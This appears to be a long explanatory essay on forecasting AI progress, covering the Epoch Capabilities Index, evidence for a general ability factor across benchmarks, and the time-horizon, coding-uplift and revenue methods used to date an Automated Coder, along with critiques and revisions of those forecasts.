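A model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the idea that a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard for it. The curve fits this idea because it is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends.

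In an invented example, two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes both and scores 80% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. By the formula, A is 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty and 8.5 below the hard one's, so the tests are 22.3 points apart. Model B takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 10%, so its capability is 22 points below that test's difficulty. B and C are therefore almost equally capable, though they took different tests and B's score was five times C's.

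Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain the scores. For each model, it reports the average of the plausible capability values, with a 90% interval. The fit does not depend on a model's release date or how much compute the model used.

The numbers on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are a convention, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two. The effect of a ten-point gain depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from ECI 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

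Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number". A manager can picture a task that takes a week, but not what an AI with an ECI of 166 could do. The claim that the gap from 150 to 160 equals the gap from 140 to 150 also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because with a different shape the models could stay in the same order but be spaced differently.

The score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall ECI at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable leads 167 to 164. The software score seems more relevant to forecasting automated coding, but the AI Futures Model uses the overall one.

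### A straight line from compute to ECI

ECI provides the measure of performance that effective compute lacks. To connect the two, the AI Futures Project assumes that ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Two facts from August 2026 fix the line: the leading ECI was 161, and it was growing by 15 points a year. If E is effective compute, E₀ is its August 2026 value and g is the number of OOMs by which it was then growing each year,

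ECI = 161 + (15 / g) × log₁₀(E / E₀)

Suppose a milestone lies at ECI 191, 30 points up. If g is 1, each OOM adds 15 points and the milestone is 2 OOMs away. If g is 1.5, each OOM adds 10 points and the milestone is 3 OOMs away. Either way, it takes two years to reach at the current pace. A mistake about g therefore has little effect on the milestone's date while growth is steady, but it matters more if compute runs short or research speeds up later in the simulation.

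A mistake about the 15 points is worse. If they came from an unusually good year and the lasting rate is 10, then with g at 1 the milestone is 3 OOMs away instead of 2, and reaching it takes three years. One of the group's forecasters suspects that progress in 2026 may have been above trend.

Using the line also means assuming an answer to the dispute about measuring down and up. The group explains that each OOM of training compute adds a constant number of ECI points, while better software adds a constant number of points a year at any given compute. Under these assumptions, old and new software improve equally with scale, so the efficiency gain is the same whether one measures it down or up. The assumptions also imply that old software could reach any score with enough compute, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used the chess example to deny.

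## Whether one number can stand for capability

A model that reads a milestone's date off effective compute or ECI assumes that one number is enough to describe what an AI can do. The argument for this has three premises:

1. AI models that do better on one kind of task generally do better on others.
2. This will still be true of models far more capable than today's.
3. Every skill that a milestone requires improves along with this shared ability.

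Good evidence supports the first premise. The other two are much less certain, and a milestone such as ASI, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, depends on all three.

### Scores that rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variance between test-takers as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). In AI models, the figure is usually higher.

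Early studies of AI disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found only one. Analyses from 2026 mostly support a single dominant factor. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) and Krakauer's analysis.

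| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor | Average correlation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.63 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 0.72 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | up to 65 | up to 163 | almost 70% | 0.70 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Krakauer, without the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% | 0.71 |

The last column is a rough estimate of r, the correlation between tests, to make the studies easier to compare. It assumes that every pair among a study's k tests has the same correlation, in which case one factor explains (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance. Five unrelated tests would still give 20%, so the common factor looks stronger than it is when a study has few tests. Solving for r removes this effect.

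Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a similar figure, a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks on different subjects (0.68) as between benchmarks on the same subject (0.79).

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even if tall ten-year-olds know no more words than short ones. Similarly, a model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis, which cut the common factor's share from 90% to 77%. So a model that does well for its release date on one test still tends to do well for its release date on the others.

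The common factor is weaker in the data behind ECI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes only benchmarks created since 2023 and finds that the first factor explains about half the variance. The second factor is barely larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The developer's priorities seem to have had a small effect on the scores.

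Krakauer puts more weight on the differences that remain after the common factor is removed. The remainders of the five scores have an average correlation of −0.24, which is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another, because noise would give nearly the same result. When five scores have roughly equal weight in the common factor, removing it leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so their average correlation has to be close to −0.25. Hard mathematics stays positively correlated with hard science, and school arithmetic with coding. These two pairs are more informative because they suggest some real grouping of skills beneath the common factor, although 19 models is a small sample.

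The best evidence for an ability shared across tasks may be how well it predicts scores on new tests. Krumdick and colleagues predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error below 7%, from its answers to only 16 questions. They used several abilities per model, which gave better predictions than one, but 16 answers would have been little help if skills were mostly independent. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up most of the leading models.

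### Would better models show the same pattern?

These correlations could arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one.

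Decathletes illustrate how a correlation between abilities can be contingent on training. Those who train hardest tend to be better at both the javelin and the 1,500 metres because they practise both. The correlation would disappear if half of them gave up the javelin.

AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early language models, trained to predict text, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers the Claude factor slight evidence for the contingent world. The heavy spending on training material for particular industries is stronger evidence, but it is inconclusive because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

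In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a benchmark score measures skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two systems score equally well on a game, but one learned it from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million. Only the first is likely to pick up an unfamiliar game quickly. If Chollet is right, a general factor in benchmark scores could partly measure how heavily developers have prepared models for that kind of benchmark.

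This objection doesn't rule out extrapolation. A milestone like the Automated Coder is defined by what an AI can do, regardless of how it learned, and developers can keep training AIs in more skills as long as they have the money and data. The forecast then depends on developers continuing to spend on all kinds of skills. That is doubtful in the later stages of takeoff, because a company that has automated its research might concentrate on research skills to speed up its own progress and neglect the rest.

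The models in these studies also have a lot in common. Krakauer points out that they learned from overlapping collections of internet text and that their developers optimise for known benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but this might not hold if people find a new method or AI redesigns its own training.

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, brought one change of method. Krakauer finds that one factor explains only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks among models released since then, down from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. But the later group contains just four models, and adding them to all the earlier ones lowers the share only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. One factor has therefore continued to explain most of the variance so far, at least in a measure dominated by the old differences between weak and strong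 models.

### Proving the Riemann hypothesis and miscounting mugs

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasted mathematical achievements like this with failures on questions that most people find easy. One of the questions is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

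The exam has 136 groups of four similar questions. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a group only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row makes small error rates look large. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer all 16 correctly only 61% of the time. The leading models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

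People also do less well against the models than the exam's premise suggests. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Nobody asked the same person a question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

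The exam is better evidence that ability is uneven. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped little with those. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score on the strict measure from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

Two models with nearly the same ECI can also have very different strengths. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the index, which equals only about seven weeks of progress at the 2026 pace. On the exam's vision questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the strict measure and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31%. The scores for reasoning and language were much closer, at 89% and 81%. Claude's refusals to answer explain only a small part of its lower overall score.

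Weak skills improve as models get better. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62% on vision, double its predecessor's score. This supports the idea that all skills eventually improve, but gives no reason to expect them to improve at the same rate.

Tasks also don't rank in the same order of difficulty for people and AI. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and AI accuracy. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was one of the easiest types for people and one of the hardest for the models. The questions were chosen to be difficult for AI, so the correlation is weak evidence about tasks in general. But it does show that the last task an AI masters before reaching a milestone may be one that nobody considered difficult.

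Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar with a psychological test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it had only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when it also had a written description. The format made no significant difference for people. The same paper reports one of the strongest results for a common factor in benchmark scores, so one factor can dominate those scores even when a model has a glaring weakness.

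Factor analysis can miss a weakness that every model shares. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities and gave both zero for storing new long-term memories. An ability on which all models score zero adds nothing to the variance, so it can't reduce the share that a common factor explains. These scores are more than a year old, but the same problem would affect any ability that today's models all lack.

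### The average and the weakest skill

Suppose a milestone requires level 6 in each of three skills. One AI has levels of 9, 9 and 3, and another has 7, 7 and 7. Both average 7, but only the second meets the milestone.

The first AI's average could still be useful for forecasting. If all its skills rise by one level a year, it reaches the milestone in three years, when its average is 10. A forecaster who knows this can set the threshold at 10. A single scale requires only that an AI's weakest skill keep a stable relationship to its average, so the AI can be better at some skills than others.

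If the weak skill instead rises by half a level a year, the wait for the milestone doubles to six years. The average then grows by 0.83 levels a year instead of 1, so a forecaster watching the average would see a slowdown of only 17%. If the weak skill stops improving, the AI will never reach the milestone, but the average will still rise by 0.67 levels a year.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that give more and more importance to weak skills. With n skills at levels s₁ to sₙ,

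average = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, gives the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit.

| Average | Skills of 9, 9 and 3 | Skills of 7, 7 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Geometric | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Harmonic | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 | 7.0 |

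The geometric mean penalises the uneven AI, but the AI would still pass at level 6. From Hendrycks and colleagues' results for GPT-5, Fourati calculates an ordinary average of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The 16% is not very meaningful because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for a zero score, which would otherwise make the geometric mean zero. A substitute a hundred times larger would have raised the result to about 25%.

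Another disadvantage of averages is that they need a common unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has one, and notes that a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Without a common unit, nobody can say how many points of coding make up for a lost point of vision. Checking each skill against its own threshold doesn't require this comparison.

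Even the most ambitious theoretical definition of intelligence is an average. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones. The definition shows that a single scale for general ability is coherent in principle, although no computer can calculate it exactly. But a high Υ doesn't guarantee that an agent can do any particular job. Each extra ten bits of description cuts an environment's weight to about a thousandth, so an agent could fail completely at a complicated human job and lose almost none of its score.

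A milestone that requires an AI to do "all tasks" depends on the weakest skill those tasks need, while an index such as ECI is closer to an average. Which skill is weakest depends on the milestone. An AI that reads pictures badly can still write most code. It may also be able to use a program to analyse the picture, though *Humanity's First Exam* did not allow this. An odd weakness is therefore less likely to hold back the Automated Coder milestone than TED-AI or ASI. Those two milestones allow an AI to fail at 5% of remote jobs, but that helps little if many jobs need the weak skill, such as reading charts and screens reliably.

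### How modellers deal with uneven skills

Modellers can track more than one skill. In the AI Futures Model, coding and research taste each improve with effective compute at their own rate. The AI Futures Project also assumes that simulations with fast progress in one skill tend to have fast progress in the other. The model therefore has two linked scales instead of one. Taste can lag behind coding, but it always improves as effective compute grows. In August 2026, the highest of the three forecasters' central estimates for how quickly taste improves was 30% above the lowest.

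One of those forecasters suggests in the AI Futures Project's August update that "epistemics and alignment", roughly an AI's ability to judge what is true and its willingness to do what people intend, could also hold back the Automated Coder. If better technical ability can't make up for weakness in these areas, coding uplift could slow once that weakness becomes the main obstacle. The forecaster adds that the problem has already reduced uplift, so the existing trend should partly reflect it. The model has no separate variable for epistemics and alignment.

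Kwa's simpler model doesn't track taste separately, so METR's note on it forecasts only when AI research will be automated, not how fast AI will improve afterward. A single capability scale is easier to defend over this shorter range because it only has to cover skills that matter for AI research.

The AI Futures Model relies most on a single number when it estimates general ability. To date TED-AI and ASI, it converts research skill into general ability with one rough parameter, which amounts to assuming the third premise. Correlations between benchmarks on different subjects give that premise some support, but they come from models that developers were trying to improve in all those subjects. The simulated company may have other priorities, and the parameter stays the same even if the company neglects the skills needed for jobs other than research.

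Hendrycks and colleagues instead define artificial general intelligence by a profile of abilities. An AI must match a well-educated adult in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and GPT-5 scored 57%. The total is an average, but AGI requires 100%, which an AI can reach only with full marks in every ability. Lower totals have the usual ambiguity of an average, since an AI with 90% might be slightly deficient in everything or completely unable to form new memories.

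This definition can't simply replace the milestones in a takeoff model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and the definition's standard, a well-educated adult, is much lower than TED-AI's standard of top experts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves open whether an AI must act on its own or only perform well when prompted. The difference matters for an AI that is supposed to run a research project without people.

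The model that Krumdick and colleagues use for predicting test scores suggests a compromise. They give each AI a general ability θ and several special abilities φ₁, φ₂ and so on. As in the ECI formula, a question has a difficulty δ and a slope α. It also has a weight w for each special ability, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … − δ)))

A takeoff model could forecast θ from compute and let each special ability change at its own rate. But the formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. A milestone that requires every skill would therefore still need a separate threshold for each. With ten skills, a modeller would have to choose ten thresholds and ten growth rates, mostly by guesswork.

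The modeller would also have to decide how closely the skills' arrival dates are linked. Suppose a milestone needs ten skills and each has a 90% chance of reaching its threshold by 2030. If all ten always arrive together, the milestone also has a 90% chance. If they arrive independently, its chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The factor analyses don't show where between these figures the true chance lies, because they measure how scores vary among existing models, not whether the last missing skills will arrive at the same time.

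## Estimating when coding will be fully automated

The AI Futures Model dates the Automated Coder (AC) in two steps. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AC would need, and the simulation calculates when the leading company will have that much. Nobody has built an AC, so the forecasters must base their estimate on extending a trend that is already observable. The December 2025 version used the time horizon. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

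All three methods need a guess about how today's trend relates to an AI that can replace every coder. The rest of the simulation is the same for each method, and includes slower future growth in chips and staff, as well as AI's help with research along the way.

### How long a task is long enough?

The time-horizon method starts with the length of task that an AI must complete 80% of the time before it could replace a company's coders. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this length for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks matched a company's real work and the times came from the best engineers. He raised this to ten years to allow for the tasks and people that METR uses.

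The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold, starting from the 15-minute horizon and 4.5-month doubling time they assumed for March 2025. It leaves out any help from AI.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
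| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ eightyfold. That difference shifts the forecast date by more than two years if doublings take a constant time, but by only eight months if they speed up. This helps explain why both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method.

Kokotajlo was also unsure of the threshold for the AC, and in December 2025 he wondered whether it would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, and ten doublings would take more than three years at a rate of one every four months. He later cut his threshold from three years to one, but he didn't base the change on any new measurement of what a coder's job requires.

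### Doublings that get faster

In the AI Futures Model, the horizon depends on effective compute and not directly on the date. If the next doubling takes t orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after takes d × t, the one after that d² × t, and so on. Altogether, n doublings take

t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Growth is exponential when d is 1, because every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. When d is below 1, growth is superexponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after effective compute increases by t / (1 − d), where t is the increase needed for the next doubling. If effective compute grows steadily, t can be measured in months instead. For example, if the next doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite in about 42 years when d is 0.99, eight years when it is 0.95 and four years when it is 0.9.

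The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives Lifland's second reason to expect d to be below 1, besides the argument that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. The argument is that getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge that differs from task to task, while getting from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes general skills such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI uses these skills repeatedly within a long task, so a small improvement in them helps throughout the task. One reason for doubt is that companies have far more examples of short tasks to train on than of year-long ones.

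Lifland estimated d by judging how much harder some jumps are than others, without looking at the values of d that his answers implied. He judged that going from one week to four weeks takes about two thirds as much progress as going from one hour to four hours, which implies a d of 0.93. He also estimated that going from one year to four years takes only about an eighth as much progress as going from one week to four weeks, which implies a d of 0.7.

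No single d fits both answers. Lifland chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fit past data poorly. At 0.92, going from one year to four years takes about five eighths as much progress as going from one week to four weeks. That ratio is nearly five times his own estimate. He concedes that the formula matches his intuitions poorly, but he did not find a better one that was as simple.

Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he now gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, up from 45% in the original model, but that his belief in eventual acceleration doesn't depend much on the trend so far. He named the shape of the acceleration and the disagreement about the threshold as the method's two biggest limitations.

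METR reports that Kwa found changing d alone could move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 parameters, switching to exponential growth delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the date forward to 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether to keep the threshold fixed in these comparisons, because someone who rejects superexponential growth may also mean something different by a one-year task.

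### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. One of its points, which follows from the formula above, is that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on t and d but not on the current horizon. In the AI 2027 model, that date is 45 months away whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond tasks.

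The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who assumes a shorter horizon today should also assume a longer doubling time today, since doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. This answers the thought experiment well, but it doesn't make the date more secure, because the date still depends on a recent growth rate and a guess about d. The group agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures.

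titotal also showed that the model gave implausible results when run backwards, and much of this turned out to be a bug. The model was supposed to raise the research speedup from AI gradually, from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder in Lifland's median case. The part above 1, which is what AI adds, should have grown by a constant factor. Halfway to the milestone, the speedup would then have been

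1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code applied the constant factor to the whole speedup instead, which gave

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

The mistaken formula soon gives values below 1 when it is run backwards in time, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Fixing the formula moved the median estimate nine months later.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes that delayed the forecast by 18 months, mostly because the original model made too little allowance for software improvements getting harder to find. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The corrected median was still well inside Lifland's original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039.

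titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The group answered that some decisions depend on AI timelines whether or not anyone makes a forecast. Someone choosing whether to go to law school, for example, is betting that legal careers will last long enough to repay the cost. The group thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building models, but it doesn't answer the objection to this one, that its most influential parameter had little support.

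### Where the extra five years came from

With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the AI 2027 model and in December 2031 in the December 2025 model. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
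| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The first row combines two corrections. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so the same boost achieves less over time. The old model also overestimated how much AIs well short of the milestone would speed up research. The bug that titotal found caused about half of this overestimate, and an optimistic method of interpolating between today and the milestone caused the rest.

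The last row corrects a model that counted only labour, so that AI coders could speed up research without any more compute.

Almost all of the five-year delay came from revising the model. Only about 0.6 years came from new evidence about AI, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the forecasters' medians implied. Even that estimate leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which did well on the 50% horizon. The change was smaller for anyone who preferred the exponential version of the old model, which already gave September 2028.

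By April 2026, Lifland's median for the AC had moved earlier, from early 2032 to mid 2030, partly because of faster growth in horizons, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by a similar amount.

### Extrapolating uplift

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift. The simple version of this method needs only three numbers:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

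The calculation subtracts 1 from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the AC around May 2028.

His figure for current uplift is a compromise between a controlled study, which found as little as 1.04, and a survey of Anthropic staff, which averaged 4. His doubling time is longer than the 3.5 months he gets from the staff surveys, partly because colleagues he trusts think the growth is slower. The table shows how many months after August 2026 the AC would arrive for other values, with the threshold still at 20.

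| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 71 |

An uplift of 1.2 that doubles every eight months delays the AC to early 2031. The threshold matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the uplift that the full model implies at the AC in the median case, adds less than four months, and raising it to 100 adds a year. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the method's main advantage over the time horizon, where plausible thresholds can be ten doublings apart. Its main disadvantage is that uplift is harder to measure.

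One objection to the simple formula is that faster human coders don't prove that AI can work without them. The full model instead dates the AC using its S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve levels off at 105%, and the AC arrives when it crosses 100%. Today's uplift determines AI's current position on the curve, and the growth of uplift determines how fast AI moves up it.

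This answers the objection only by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the curve, and a simplified calculation shows that the date depends heavily on that shape. Let f be the share of coding tasks that AI can do, let uplift be 1 / (1 − f), and let capability grow steadily. If uplift is 2 today and the doubling time is five months, f reaches 100% in 16 months with a ceiling of 120%, 23 months with a ceiling of 105%, and 34 months with a ceiling of 101%. With a ceiling of 100%, it never does. All four curves match today's uplift and its current growth equally well. If a few coding tasks turn out to be far harder for AI than the rest, this may not show up in the uplift data until AI can do nearly all the others.

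### Extrapolating revenue

The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in August 2026 the index was rising by 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so their median estimate of current growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess the leading company's annual revenue when it first has an AC, and use the fitted curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score and an amount of effective compute.

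The definition of the AC does not specify that revenue, and the estimated date depends on it. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the AC is about 15 months away when the threshold is ten times today's revenue, and about 31 months away when it is a hundred times. A company could also have an AC and earn little from it because it keeps the model for its own research, or multiply its sales without getting closer to an AC by finding more customers for its existing AI. The group acknowledges that the fit ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers, and tries to allow for these by intuition.

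In December 2025, the AI Futures Project tried a cruder extrapolation, extending AI companies' revenue until it matched the size of the world economy. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That threshold at least has a clear meaning, since AI would be doing most of the world's paid work, but it doesn't show when coding in particular would be automated.

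### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. The methods also use different data, so an error in METR's tasks, for example, wouldn't affect the revenue figures.

But once each method has set the compute needed for an AC, all three use the same simulation, with the same forecasts of chips and staff. All three also extend recent progress, so if 2026 was an unusually fast year, as one of the forecasters suspects it might have been, all three dates are too early. Each method also has at least one input that could reasonably move the date by a year or more. With inputs this uncertain, close agreement is partly luck, or a sign that one person's general sense of the timing influenced all the guesses.

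Estimates vary more between forecasters than between methods. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the AC was about two years earlier than Lifland's, although both used the same model and METR data. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), pointed out that their forecasts for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI had not drawn closer either. One of the forecasters replied that this was somewhat concerning.

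Kokotajlo's fourth method compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, the AC arrives in mid 2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This isn't independent evidence for the date either, because it stretches the group's own schedule.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa built the simpler model for METR partly to avoid using the time horizon, which he considers too poorly defined to determine how fast its doublings should speed up. He expected more direct measures, such as uplift, to give a narrower range of dates. His model therefore starts from software efficiency, which he assumes was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while the research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

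The most influential inputs are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate more of the work. For the second input, Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%. He writes this factor as e^(1/v), with 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

A hand calculation gets close to his answer. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in January 2026, because 2.6 × 5 is 13. If it kept that pace, and f is the share of research tasks that AI could do at the time,

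years to 99% = (1/v) × (ln 99 + ln((1 − f) / f)) / ln 13

Setting f to 37.5% and 1/v to 2.85, the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, gives 5.7 years, or autumn 2031. Across the full ranges, the date runs from autumn 2028 to spring 2035. Kwa's simulation also includes AI's help with research, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slowing growth in chips and staff, and its median is in 2032. The date therefore depends mainly on today's growth rate and on a guess about v.

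Kwa assumed that automation stays below 100%, that time horizons don't grow superexponentially, and that extra output on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage on the others. All three assumptions push the date later. He also assumed that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour, which pushes the date earlier. The AI Futures Model limits how far compute can substitute for labour.

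From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his own model, the date is later only if automation is slow and ideas get harder to find very quickly. His result shows that a model can forecast a date in the early 2030s without assuming superexponential growth in time horizons or superhuman research taste. It is weaker as an independent check on the AI Futures Model, because Kwa based his model on that one and took his parameters from other timelines models and informal conversations. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

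### The November 2026 revision

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By their definition, a SAR must also qualify as an AC, so they also expect coding to be automated by then. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

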